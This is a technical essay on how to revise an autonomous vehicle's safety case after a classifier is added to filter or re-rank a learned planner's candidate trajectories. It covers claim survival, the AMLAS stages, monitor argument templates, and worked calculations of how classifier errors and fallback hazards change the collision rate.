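# Revising the safety case of a learned system after adding a classifier that filters or re-ranks its outputs

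## What the added classifier does and what the safety case said before it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Developers of self-driving vehicles write one to justify removing the human from the driver's seat, and regulators, customers and outside assessors may read it. The argument applies to a particular version of the system, so when engineers change the system, someone has to work out which parts of the argument still hold.

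Many learned systems now propose several outputs at each step instead of one, and a second component, such as a classifier, rejects some of them or picks the one to use. Adding a classifier complicates the safety case because the existing evidence came from tests of outputs that the original component chose by itself, and the combined system may emit different ones. The extra check can strengthen the case, weaken it, or leave it based on tests of behaviour that the system no longer shows.

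### A planner and a fragment of its safety case

Suppose a car carries a learned planner, a neural network that takes in sensor data and proposes 64 trajectories several times a second. A trajectory specifies where the car would be at each moment over the next few seconds. The planner assigns each one a probability and outputs the most probable, which the car follows. In this example the planner is the generator, the 64 trajectories are its candidate pool, and the one it outputs is the original pick. The planner is invented, but its design is ordinary. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing planners that propose 20 and 8 candidates per scene.

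A small piece of the planner's safety case might look like this:

- Claim: on two-lane urban streets, the car collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes around a parked vehicle.
- Argument: the simulated streets resemble the ones where the car will operate, the simulator reproduces the movement of the car and other traffic well enough for results to carry over, and the number of collisions in simulation is low enough to rule out a true rate above 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.
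- Evidence: in 100,000 simulated passes, the car collided 4 times.

The claim is a statement that could turn out to be false. The evidence is what somebody observed. The argument gives the reasons for thinking that the observation supports the claim, and it contains most of the assumptions. The list leaves out the assumption that whatever chose the trajectories in the simulator also chooses them on the street, because with a single planner nobody would think to write it down.

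Real safety cases have the same parts on a much larger scale. Aurora (2024), a developer of driverless trucks, describes one whose top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five sub-claims support it, covering normal operation, faults and failures, the resolution of safety issues as they arise, foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the trustworthiness of the company. The full tree has 460 claims, and Aurora says that thousands of items of evidence support them. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* separates product evidence, such as test plans and results, from process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough rigour, review and independence. Aurora holds that a claim needs both. The four collisions above are product evidence, while a record of who reviewed the simulator settings would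 be process evidence.

Assessors tend to judge the argument and the evidence separately. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) sets out a credibility assessment with one part for each, and Wagner's *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2026) assesses the argument first and then the quality of the evidence. The separation is useful here because adding a classifier doesn't change the evidence, which is that the car collided in four of the 100,000 passes, but the argument from that evidence to the claim may no longer hold.

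### Three ways to attach the classifier

The car comes up behind a delivery van blocking half its lane, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Of the planner's 64 candidates, 44 stop behind the van, 14 wait for the other car to pass and then creep round the van, and 6 pull out immediately into the oncoming car's path. The original pick is one of those 6, perhaps because the human drivers in the training data usually found the opposite lane empty.

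In a filter with a fallback, the classifier looks only at the original pick. If it accepts the trajectory, the car drives it. If it rejects the trajectory, the car carries out the fallback, a fixed action for when no acceptable candidate is left, such as a controlled stop. Here the classifier ought to reject the pull-out, and the car brakes behind the van. Whether that is safe depends partly on who is driving behind. What makes this arrangement attractive for a safety case is that, in any given scene, the car does either what the old planner would have done or the fallback. (After a stop, of course, the planner may face scenes that it would not otherwise have got into.)

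A filter that requests another candidate after a rejection checks the planner's second most probable trajectory, then continues down the pool until it accepts one. If it runs out of candidates, it uses the fallback. In the van scene, the second choice may well be another of the 6, pulling out twenty centimetres wider. Each additional candidate gives the classifier another chance to accept a bad trajectory. This arrangement can also cause a crash that the planner alone would have avoided. If the planner's first choice was to wait, the classifier might mistakenly reject it and then mistakenly accept a pull-out.

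A re-ranker scores all 64 candidates and outputs the highest-scoring one. The planner's own preference doesn't affect the choice unless engineers include it in the score. With a good re-ranker, the car creeps round the van after the other car has passed, which is better than staying behind the van. But a re-ranker that underestimates the speed of approaching cars may score one of the 6 pull-outs highest because it makes the most progress, even in scenes where the planner would have waited.

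Li and colleagues built a re-ranker of this kind. They froze two planners, DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser, trained a separate scorer for each, and let the scorer choose from the planner's unchanged pool of trajectories. They tested both pairs on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned trajectories in a simulation where the surrounding traffic does not react. Its Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) runs from 0 to 100 and combines checks on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision, progress and comfort. The score rose from 88.1 to 89.5 for DiffusionDrive and from 89.0 to 89.9 for MeanFuser.

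MeanFuser's sub-scores are more useful to a safety engineer than its total. Road-boundary compliance rose from 97.0 to 98.3 and progress from 82.8 to 85.1, but the collision sub-score fell from 98.6 to 98.3 and time to collision from 95.0 to 93.7. The 0.3-point drop is weak evidence that collisions got worse, particularly as the figures for the bare planner come from a different paper, and the collision sub-score did not change under the newer version of the metric. Still, the higher total does not support a claim about collisions.

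### Counting the classifier's mistakes

A classifier can accept an unsafe candidate or reject a safe one, and each kind of mistake needs its own rate. In a made-up example, engineers run a filter on 10,000 candidates taken from logged scenes and simulate every candidate to find out which ones would have ended in a collision.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
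| Safe candidates | 450 | 8,550 | 9,000 |
| All candidates | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe candidates that the classifier rejects, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe candidates that the classifier rejects, 450 of 9,000, or 5%. The acceptance rate is the share of all candidates that it lets through, 8,650 of 10,000, or 86.5%.

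Only the acceptance rate depends directly on how many unsafe candidates the generator proposes. If the same classifier is paired with a better planner, which proposes 100 unsafe candidates in 10,000 instead of 1,000, and the other two rates stay fixed, it rejects 90 unsafe candidates and 495 safe ones. The acceptance rate rises to about 94% although the classifier is no better, and about 85% of its rejections are now false alarms. A developer who reports only how often a filter intervenes therefore reveals very little about how well it works. None of these rates alone gives the crash rate of the combined system, which requires a separate calculation.

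A pool can realistically contain one unsafe candidate in ten. On NAVSIM's training scenes, Li and colleagues found that 8.4% of MeanFuser's proposals and 16.6% of DiffusionDrive's failed the collision check. The planners' own picks did much better on this check. On the test scenes, DiffusionDrive's pick scored 98.2 out of 100. The old safety case hardly had to address the many bad trajectories in the pool because the planner seldom chose them, but a re-ranker can select any of them.

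These rates fit a re-ranker less well than a filter, since a re-ranker rejects nothing outright. Engineers can compute them by choosing a score below which a candidate counts as rejected, but the car's behavior still depends on which candidate ranks highest. In one comparison over 12,146 test scenes, a re-ranker that Li and colleagues trained with their improved data still output a trajectory that broke one of the metric's pass-or-fail rules in 3.35% of scenes. This benchmark figure is not a crash rate on the road.

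### What Aurora, Waymo and NVIDIA have disclosed

Aurora's design is the closest of the three to a re-ranker. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls it a proposer-ranker architecture. One stage proposes a broad set of possible behaviours, a second scores them, and the truck starts to follow the best one. This cycle repeats many times a second. The proposing stage offers only trajectories that a truck could physically drive with suitable steering, throttle and brakes. The ranking stage handles more complicated requirements, including a rule that the truck must not avoid one expected collision by causing another.

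Aurora calls its hard rules invariants. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as an example. However, Aurora learns most of the ranking from data. It fits a reward function that makes the choices of expert human drivers the most probable, and adds labelled virtual tests for situations too rare to appear in the drivers' demonstrations.

The ranking stage mixes explicit rules with a learned scorer, and a safety case would have to treat the two differently. An engineer can read a rule and check it, but the rule still depends on perception. Bagnell points out that an instruction not to leave the roadway requires a system with a meaningful notion of "roadway", and a truck that misplaces the road edge can follow that instruction and still end up on the verge. Neither post gives the number of proposals, how often the ranker prefers an unsafe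 trajectory to a safe one, or what the truck does when every proposal breaks an invariant.

Aurora has published the top four levels of claims in its safety case, but the detailed evidence is at lower levels. Edge Case, a company that assesses autonomous systems, reviewed the case over three months and reported in 2026 that it was well structured and that hard facts backed its claims. The assessors examined the structure of the whole case but only a sample of the claims. Aurora commissioned the review, and its chief executive, Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case states that he plays no part in selecting projects or influencing reports. Edge Case's announcement contains no findings specific to the ranker.

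Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes something closer to a filter. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a separate onboard validation layer that verifies the trajectories a generative model produces. A later Waymo post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), adds that the layer is itself AI-based, checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop".

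A speed limit or a minimum gap can be a hard constraint even if the learned component that checks for violations misses some of them, and Waymo gives neither a miss rate nor a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't say what the car does after a rejection, so an outsider cannot tell whether the car goes straight to a fallback or tries another trajectory. Waymo calls the layer independent, but in the earlier post a single decoder produces both the trajectories and signals for validating them, so it is unclear whether the trajectories and their validation could fail together.

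Waymo publishes results for the car as a whole. With well over 100 million fully autonomous miles driven, it claims a more than ten-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. If the comparison is sound, it is good evidence for the combined system. But it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed, so an engineer can't use the figure to justify adding a similar layer to another planner.

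NVIDIA's driving software for carmakers pairs two complete stacks. In the version announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, an end-to-end stack handles the core driving, using a learned model to turn sensor data into a trajectory. A classical safety stack runs in parallel and adds redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA calls this second stack "safety-certified" on its product page but doesn't name the certificate or its scope there. In a later account of its robotaxi software, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds.

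How the two stacks settle a disagreement is less clear, and the descriptions from NVIDIA's executives do not quite match. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026*, chief executive Jensen Huang said a "policy and safety evaluator" switches back to the simpler guardrail system when confidence is low. Se, who interviewed NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, during a test drive, describes a veto instead. The end-to-end model detects a gap and proposes a right turn at a red light where the rules forbid it, and the classical stack blocks the turn.

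The car may well do both, but each needs a different argument in the safety case. A veto stops one action but does not determine what the car does next. In Huang's version, the filter falls back to an entire second planner, so the safety case must also cover that planner's driving and the handover to it. NVIDIA does not explain in these accounts how the evaluator measures confidence or how often it makes the wrong decision. The CLA also relies on its driver, who supervises and remains responsible because it is a Level 2 system. As Se notes, a Level 4 car has to perform the fallback itself.

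None of the three companies' accounts shows a safety case both before and after a check was added, which is the comparison the engineer with the 64-trajectory planner needs. The planner's weights haven't changed, and the 100,000 simulated passes, with their 4 collisions, are still on file. But the car now does something behind the parked van that the old planner would not have done, so the engineer has to work out which parts of the old argument still hold.

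## Sorting the old claims into those that survive and those that do not

The engineer can begin without new tests by listing every claim in the old safety case and checking whether its evidence covers the whole pool of candidate trajectories or only the one the planner ranked first. Road tests cover only the top-ranked trajectories, because the car never drove any others. If a re-ranker now selects the candidate that the planner ranked 17th, the car follows a trajectory that the old system would have discarded, and a million uneventful kilometres on top-ranked trajectories are weak evidence about its safety.

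Evidence that does not depend on how the system chooses its outputs, such as the record of who reviewed the simulator settings, is as good as it was before. Claims that seem unrelated to that choice still need checking, though. A claim about brake wear, for example, may no longer hold if the new fallback brakes hard several times a day.

Sorting the claims is faster if each item of evidence is labeled with the version of the system that produced it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a pattern for systems that keep changing, which calls for timestamps and automatic traceability to earlier versions. The label for the 100,000 simulated passes around a parked vehicle would be "planner alone, most probable candidate".

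If the simulator logged all 64 candidates at every step, the engineer can keep part of that evidence by applying the classifier to the logs. If the classifier would have kept every original choice in a run and adds no delay, the recorded outcome still holds because the car would have driven exactly as before. In the other runs, the recording is valid only up to the first different choice, and the rest needs a new simulation. Dropping these runs instead would bias the result, since a useful classifier intervenes mostly in difficult scenes.

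### Four kinds of claim

Claims about what the planner emits mostly fall into four kinds. How each one fares depends on how the engineers attached the classifier.

| Old claim | Filter with a fallback | Filter that tries the next candidate | Re-ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car can physically drive every candidate | Survives, but the fallback needs its own proof | Survives, but the fallback needs its own proof | Survives |
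| The car collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes | Survives as an upper limit if the fallback is no riskier than the picks it replaces | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| The car drives much as a careful human would | Survives except where the car stops | Weakens as the filter goes further down the pool | Weakens most |
| The car sticks to a manoeuvre from one planning cycle to the next | Can fail when the car alternates between driving and stopping | Can fail through stopping or a change of candidate | Can fail through a change of candidate |

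A claim is true by construction when the generator cannot produce a counterexample. Aurora's proposing stage offers only paths that a truck can physically drive, so the truck can drive whichever path the ranker picks. This guarantee does not cover a controlled stop or a trajectory that a later component has altered, because neither is among the paths the proposing stage offers.

The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a later stage can remove such a guarantee. Its first stage builds 64 proposals by passing controls through a bicycle model, a simplified vehicle with one front and one rear wheel, so each proposal respects that model's geometry. A second stage corrects the positions and headings directly, so the corrected trajectories are no longer guaranteed to respect that geometry. A learned scorer then picks one of them. The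 chosen trajectory may well be drivable, since the training targets had to pass tracking checks, but the engineer now has to measure whether it is.

Claims about an average failure rate are less robust because the average depends on what chooses the outputs. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) includes this dependence in its notation for perception components, such as object detectors. P<sub>C</sub>(MCrash) is the probability that the vehicle is in a crash state caused by a misperception when it uses component C. The paper also attaches C to the distribution of camera frames and outputs that occur while the vehicle drives. For the planner, the old evidence bounds a probability in which C is the planner alone, but the new claim needs a bound in which C is the planner plus the classifier. The two probabilities could be close, but the revised safety case has to argue that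 they are.

Resemblance to human driving matters for safety because other road users rely on it. For example, a driver in the opposite lane expects the car behind the van to wait. The planner's most probable trajectory was roughly the one its training drivers would most likely have driven. A re-ranker instead picks the trajectory with the highest score, which need not resemble human driving. Rao and colleagues bent recorded human trajectories into smooth alternatives, simulated them against logged traffic, and kept those that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 and passed further checks. This left 2.61 million alternatives across 95,998 scenes, or about 27 per scene, each at least 0.25 metres on average from every other one kept for that scene. This variety is useful for training a planner, but it is a problem for the old claim because a typical scene has many high-scoring paths that the human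 did not take.

This should be less of a problem for Aurora's ranker because it was fitted to the choices of expert drivers. But if the old safety case cited the average distance between the planner's chosen path and a human's, the engineer has to measure that distance again on the trajectories the ranker outputs.

### A new hazard: changing plans halfway

Suppose the car behind the van starts to creep around it. At the next planning cycle, the scores shift slightly and a trajectory that stops ranks first, so the car brakes with its front half in the opposite lane. A cycle later, the creeping trajectory ranks first again. Each plan would have been safe if the car had followed it to the end, but switching between them stopped the car where neither plan would have left it. The planner alone can also switch like this, and the old tests covered the ways it does so, but they did not cover the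 new ones that the classifier introduces.

A filter can cause the same problem if it accepts the creeping trajectory, then rejects a nearly identical one half a second later and commands a stop.

*From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measures this kind of switching as temporal plan instability, the distance between where one plan ends and where the next plan would put the car at that same moment. At intersections, the instability was 1.51 metres for Urban Driver, a planner that produces a single trajectory, and 3.65 metres for PGP, which chooses among several. Giving PGP a navigation goal, which removed much of the ambiguity about where to go, reduced it to 2.80 metres. The paper attributes the instability to toggling between candidates and suggests that its naive method of choosing among them may be the cause. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (2025) similarly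 criticizes multi-candidate planners in general for overlooking the inconsistency that arises when the highest score moves from one candidate to another.

Rao and colleagues caution that higher scores for single plans need not imply consistency between successive plans. In one comparison, they found that extended comfort, a measure of that consistency, fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Switching between candidates could cause such a drop, as could changes to the candidates themselves. MomAD, the planner from *Don't Shake the Wheel*, does not fully fix the problem. *MomADv2* (2026) reports an average consistency error only 6.6% lower than MomAD's. In an example from *Not All History Helps* (2026), the endpoints of MomAD's plans drift further apart over three consecutive cycles.

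All of these measure how steady a planner's output is. They show that planners change their plans, but not how often a change causes a crash. I still expect an assessor to want this instability in the hazard list, because a check on individual trajectories can miss it entirely. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-argument templates at the consultancy Adelard, point out that a monitor may not detect unstable outputs if each one stays inside the permitted envelope.

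One remedy is to penalise switching between manoeuvres. *Spatiotemporal motion planning with combinatorial reasoning for autonomous driving* (2022) adds a consistency cost for changing from the previously selected manoeuvre. The safety case then needs a claim about the size of that cost, since a high cost may also delay braking for a child.

### When a filter can only help

A developer may object that a filter blocks dangerous outputs and creates none, so the combined system cannot be worse than the planner, and the old collision rate still holds as an upper limit. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020), which reports on an earlier Adelard-led project, does recommend considering monitors as a way to reduce the trust needed in learned components.

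The objection is right under four conditions:

- The planner itself stays the same, including its timing. At 50 km/h, a filter that takes a tenth of a second delays each plan by 1.4 metres of road.
- The car drives either the original pick or the fallback. A filter that tries the next candidate fails this condition.
- Across the scenes where the filter intervenes, the fallback leads to no more harm than the rejected picks would have. This includes harm that comes later, such as a rear-end collision or a bad position in the next scene.
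- Nobody relaxes anything in exchange. If the company raises the speed limit or removes the safety driver because there is now a filter, the old rate no longer describes the system.

The fallback condition is the difficult one. It is easy to meet for a warehouse robot alone in an aisle, where stopping adds almost no risk, but stopping a car on a busy street is more dangerous. If the planner collides in 4 of 100,000 passes, nearly all rejections will interrupt a safe pass unless false alarms are extremely rare, so the risk from an unnecessary stop matters a great deal. Bloomfield and colleagues give this as one reason to doubt a monitor argument: a guard that intervenes too often can make the wider system unsafe. Among other responses, they suggest analysing the trade-off between false positives and false negatives and simulating the wider system early in the design.

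The engineer may find the conditions plausible but be only fairly sure that they hold. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the usual practice of either keeping all the old evidence or discarding it. They treat "no worse than the existing system" as a separate claim and attach a confidence to it. They then consider every prior belief consistent with a few stated constraints and report the lowest resulting confidence in the safety claim.

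In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the chance of failure per scenario is at most 1 in 10,000. The target is a summer failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, confidence in the target is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899, so the 1,000 old winter scenarios replace roughly 120 new summer ones.

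That exchange rate does not transfer directly to an added classifier. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues keep the vehicle fixed and leave software changes to future work. Their theorem assumes evidence without failures, while the planner has four recorded collisions. They could also support their 90% confidence with weather and traffic data showing fewer adverse scenarios in summer, whereas confidence that a filter does no harm has to come from measuring the filter and its fallback. Their practice of stating "no worse than before" as a claim that needs evidence, rather than using it as a reason to skip the revision, does carry over.

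### Going through the AMLAS stages

The four kinds of claim cover the planner's outputs, but a safety case also contains claims about requirements, data and training. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is a convenient checklist for these. It divides the assurance of a learned component into six stages, each of which produces a piece of the safety argument. The classifier has to go through all six because it is a new learned component, while the planner has to repeat only some of them.

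In Stage 1 of AMLAS, scoping, the engineer decides which of the system's safety requirements each component has to meet. The engineer must redo this stage because the description of the system has changed. AMLAS lets the engineer ask less of the planner where other components that are not machine-learned provide redundancy, but as written this doesn't cover a learned classifier.

Stage 2 turns the allocated requirements into measurable ones. If the classifier is a filter with a fallback, the planner's old requirement on its original pick can stay. If it re-ranks, that requirement has to become one on the pool of candidates, for example that at least one is acceptable in a stated share of scenes, because even a perfect ranker can't choose an acceptable candidate from a pool that contains none. The classifier needs limits on both its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Hawkins and colleagues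 warn that relying on a single measure tends to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but still behave in unintended ways.

The planner can keep its stage 3 data if nobody retrains it. The classifier needs its own development, internal test and verification sets, which must include the poor candidates that the old evidence barely covered. Rao and colleagues kept 3,072 trajectories per scene for training their scorer, ranging from excellent ones to outright failures. They also relabelled candidates after the correction stage, because a correction can change a trajectory's outcome and make earlier labels, like earlier test results, out of date.

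Whether the claims from Stage 4, model learning, survive depends on how the engineers trained the classifier. Freezing the planner, as Li and colleagues did, leaves its training record intact. In Rao and colleagues' design, training the scorer also updates scene features that the rest of the planner uses. This changes the planner too, so the old evidence about its pool of candidate plans no longer applies. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues note in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that engineers may not be able to predict how even small changes to the development data will affect a model.

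Stage 5 of AMLAS requires at least one verification activity for every safety requirement, using data the developers have not seen. The planner's results remain valid for requirements that did not change, but a requirement rewritten at stage 2 has no result yet, even if the old test report contains a similar-looking number.

Stage 6, deployment, must be repeated in every case, because AMLAS (Hawkins and colleagues) requires it for each update as well as for the first release. The engineer tests the integrated car against a defined set of operational scenarios, checks the worst-case computing time, and adds false alarms and switching between plans to the log of predicted erroneous behaviour. AMLAS also suggests shadow deployment, in which the new system runs in the real environment while a stable one stays in control. This would show how often the classifier would intervene on real streets,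 but not what happens after a stop, because the car does not act on the classifier's output.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, so it suits the classifier rather well. How the planner, classifier and fallback work together belongs in the wider system safety case.

Picardi and colleagues propose analysing a change before reapplying AMLAS to the affected parts, to keep the revision proportionate. People who understand the safety case assess the impact, record their reasoning in a change impact report, and choose an update strategy that leaves some of the case fixed. The proposal concerns retrained models and is still a concept with open challenges, but the report is a good place for the sorted list of claims. Each entry needs the claim, the system version its evidence came from, the verdict, and the reason for the verdict, even if the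 claim is unaffected.

### Rewriting the argument

Adelard's monitor template supplies a shape for the revised argument. It has one claim for the learned component, one for the guards that watch it, one for the recovery action, and a side claim that justifies combining them. Bloomfield and colleagues remark that there is nothing remarkable in the structure itself and that the important reasoning sits in the side claim. Applied to the planner, with a filter as the guard and a controlled stop as the recovery action, it looks like this:

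| Part of the argument | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The car collides in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes around a parked vehicle | Same wording, but about the planner, filter and stop together |
| Planner | No separate claim | The planner's own picks collide in fewer than 1 in 10,000 passes. Evidence: 4 collisions in 100,000 simulated passes |
| Filter | None | The filter rejects at least a stated share of unsafe picks and at most a stated share of safe ones, in time for the car to react. Evidence: still to collect |
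| Stop | None | The car can stop without causing a collision wherever the filter may reject a pick. Evidence: still to collect |
| Combination | Unwritten assumption that the most probable candidate is the one the car drives | Together the parts meet the top claim, allowing for delay, shared failures and repeated switching. Evidence: still to collect |

The old evidence used to support the top claim directly and now supports a claim about one part of the system. Adding the filter may provide a second line of support, but it also leaves three cells empty.

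Intervention logs alone are not enough to fill in the filter's cell. *CUBICS* (2026) notes that runtime monitors typically report whether a constraint was violated but do not quantify confidence in a failure probability.

Bloomfield and colleagues also list "defeaters" for their template, which are specific reasons why a claim might not hold. Several apply here: the guard takes too long, the guard and the component find the same situations difficult, or the guard goes out of date as the component or the environment changes. Another is that learning may make the guard's behaviour unverifiable. For this reason, and because guards need more assurance than the component does, the template uses machine learning only in the component. For a learned filter, the suggested remedies are to use only algorithms that engineers can verify, or to argue from measured reliability instead of correctness. The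 second is the realistic option for most neural networks, and it makes the filter's error rates part of the safety argument.

A re-ranker requires more changes to the template. Nothing crosses a boundary or triggers a recovery, so the filter and stop rows must be removed. The template instead needs a claim that the pool usually contains an acceptable candidate, a claim that the ranker emits an unsafe one in no more than a stated share of scenes, and a provision for scenes where every candidate is bad. The evidence about the original pick supports none of these, but it remains useful as a baseline for comparing the new system with the old.

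Salay and colleagues found a gap in the Adelard templates that matters for all three arrangements. The templates give a sample claim about crashes per million miles and another about the percentage of images in which a detector finds the traffic lights, but they don't show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. The revised argument for the planner has the same gap, and it needs a calculation to connect the filter's error rates to the 1 in 10,000 figure in the top claim.

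## Calculating how classifier errors change the failure rate

Four numbers are enough for a first estimate of how often the combined system fails:

- p is the share of candidates that are unsafe, meaning that the car would collide if it drove them. Take p = 0.0001, the limit in the old claim.
- s is the classifier's sensitivity. Take s = 0.9.
- f is its false-alarm rate. Take f = 0.01.
- h is the hazard of the fallback, the chance that the car collides when it carries the fallback out. Take h = 0.001.

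These values are illustrative and don't describe a real planner. We first treat each pass around a parked vehicle as a single decision. The planner proposes a trajectory, the classifier evaluates it, and the car follows the result to the end.

### A filter with a fallback

The filter sees only the original pick here, so p is the unsafe share of original picks. The car can collide in two ways. The planner may pick an unsafe trajectory that the filter accepts, which has probability p(1 − s). Or the filter may reject the pick, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback may end in a collision. The filter rejects a share R = ps + (1 − p)f of all picks, so

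failure rate = p(1 − s) + Rh

The missed picks contribute 0.00001 to the failure rate. R is 0.010089, or about 1%, so the fallback contributes another 0.00001. The total is 0.00002, one fifth of the planner's rate alone. With a sensitivity of 90%, the rate would fall to one tenth if the fallback never caused a collision. Half of the remaining collisions come from the fallback, and in 99% of the scenes where the car uses it, the planner's pick was safe.

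*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the same trade-off in protection systems, such as a nuclear reactor's, where either of two channels can order a shutdown. The second channel makes a missed shutdown less likely but may make an unwanted one more likely.

To find the point where the filter stops helping, set the failure rate equal to p and solve for h:

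break-even h = ps / R

With the illustrative values, this is 0.0089, or about 0.9%. If the fallback causes a collision more often than that, the car is safer without the filter. ps/R is also the share of rejections that are correct, here 1 in 112. In the first section's made-up example, where a tenth of the candidates were unsafe, two-thirds of the rejections were correct, so a filter could have reduced the failure rate even with a fallback that failed often.

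A better planner therefore needs a safer fallback. If the developers improve the planner tenfold, to p = 0.00001, and leave the filter and the stop unchanged, the break-even hazard falls to 0.09%. This is just below the stop's 0.1% hazard, so the filter now makes the car about 10% more likely to collide than it would be without the filter. The filter's sensitivity may also fall as the planner improves. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often wrong programs written by language models pass a fixed set of tests. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o.

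The example responds to other changes as follows:

| Change to the illustrative values | Failure rate | Compared with the planner alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000020 | 5 times lower |
| Sensitivity rises to 0.99 | 0.000011 | 9 times lower |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.001 | 0.000011 | 9 times lower |
| Sensitivity rises to 0.99 and false-alarm rate to 0.05 | 0.000051 | 2 times lower |
| Fallback hazard rises to 0.01 | 0.000111 | 11% higher |

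In this example, cutting false alarms tenfold lowers the failure rate as much as cutting misses tenfold. The fourth row shows what might happen with a stricter threshold. The filter catches nearly every unsafe pick, but the car is more than twice as likely to collide as with the laxer filter.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) remarks that a monitor that raises a warning on every input would make the neural network safe, though with bad performance. This is true of the network but not of the car. Both s and f would be 1, so the failure rate would equal h, and with the values used here the car would collide ten times as often as before.

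Iyengar measured net harm from a filter on an AI agent that wrote patches for bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues. The filter was a language model that decided whether to submit each patch. With one attempt per issue, it reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct patches. The benchmark counts submitting nothing as a failure, so h is 1, and no filter with any false alarms can help.

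Aircraft landing is a less extreme case. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) divides a model's original hazard into the part the monitor removes, called the safety gain, and the part that remains, called the residual hazard. It measures the loss of useful service separately, as an availability cost. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a vision-based landing system whose detector made errors on about 20% of images. With every monitor on, the system correctly rejected about half of the error sources at an availability cost of about 0.3.

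About a quarter of the rejections were correct if that 0.3 counts only good images that the monitors rejected, or about a third if it counts every rejection. An engineer could be sure of a benefit only if the fallback were less than a quarter as harmful as acting on a wrong detection. The availability cost alone is not enough to establish this, because converting it into a number of accidents requires a value for h.

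### What the fallback formula assumes

All four numbers must refer to the same unit. A planner produces several plans a second, and a false-alarm rate of 1% per plan is very different from 1% per pass. If a pass takes 100 plans and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, 63% of passes include at least one needless stop, and the failure rate is about 0.0006, six times the planner's own. Real false alarms probably cluster, which would lower the 63%, but an engineer who combines a per-pass p with a per-plan f will still get a badly wrong answer.

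The term p(1 − s) requires no assumption that the planner and filter fail independently if the engineer measures s on this planner's unsafe picks, in the scenes where the car will operate. If s comes from other trajectories, the assumption is needed and may be wrong, since the filter may also fail in scenes where the planner fails. For two complex channels, Littlewood and Rushby give the probability of joint failure as the product of the separate failure probabilities plus a covariance term.

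Littlewood and Rushby also describe a case where an assessor can safely multiply probabilities. If the second channel is simple enough, the assessor can state a probability that it contains no fault. Whether it contains a fault does not depend on which scene comes next, so the chance of joint failure is at most the first channel's failure probability times the probability that the second contains a fault. They add an allowance, C, for faults common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, and suggest 0.00001 as a plausible conservative value.

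For a rule-based filter that an assessor considers 99% likely to be perfect, the limit on missed collisions is then 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.01, or 0.000011. The allowance accounts for nearly all of this limit. The value of C also rests on the assumption that the channels share little or no machinery, but a rule that checks a trajectory against the planner's own map of nearby cars shares a great deal with the planner. The argument hardly applies to a learned filter. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that a "possibly perfect" machine-learning model exists for a real application, because failures are too easy to find.

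The hazard h is also an average over all uses of the fallback. Stopping behind a parked van after a false alarm may be nearly harmless, but stopping after the planner has chosen a dangerous manoeuvre may come too late. Suppose the stop still has a hazard of 0.001 after a false alarm but fails half the time after a correct rejection. The failure rate then rises to 0.000065, only a third below the planner's own. Testing the fallback in randomly chosen scenes would probably miss this problem, since correct rejections make up less than 1% of the fallback's uses.

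### A filter that asks for another candidate

If the filter keeps asking until it accepts a candidate, the failure rate is the unsafe share of the candidates it accepts. Write A for the acceptance rate, which is 1 − R:

failure rate = p(1 − s) / A

Here p must apply to every candidate the filter might reach. With the illustrative values, A is 0.9899 and the failure rate falls to 0.0000101. The reduction is nearly the tenfold one expected from the sensitivity, because the fallback no longer contributes to the failure rate.

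A real pool can run out. If the filter tries at most n candidates and then uses the fallback,

failure rate = (1 − R<sup>n</sup>) × p(1 − s) / A + R<sup>n</sup>h

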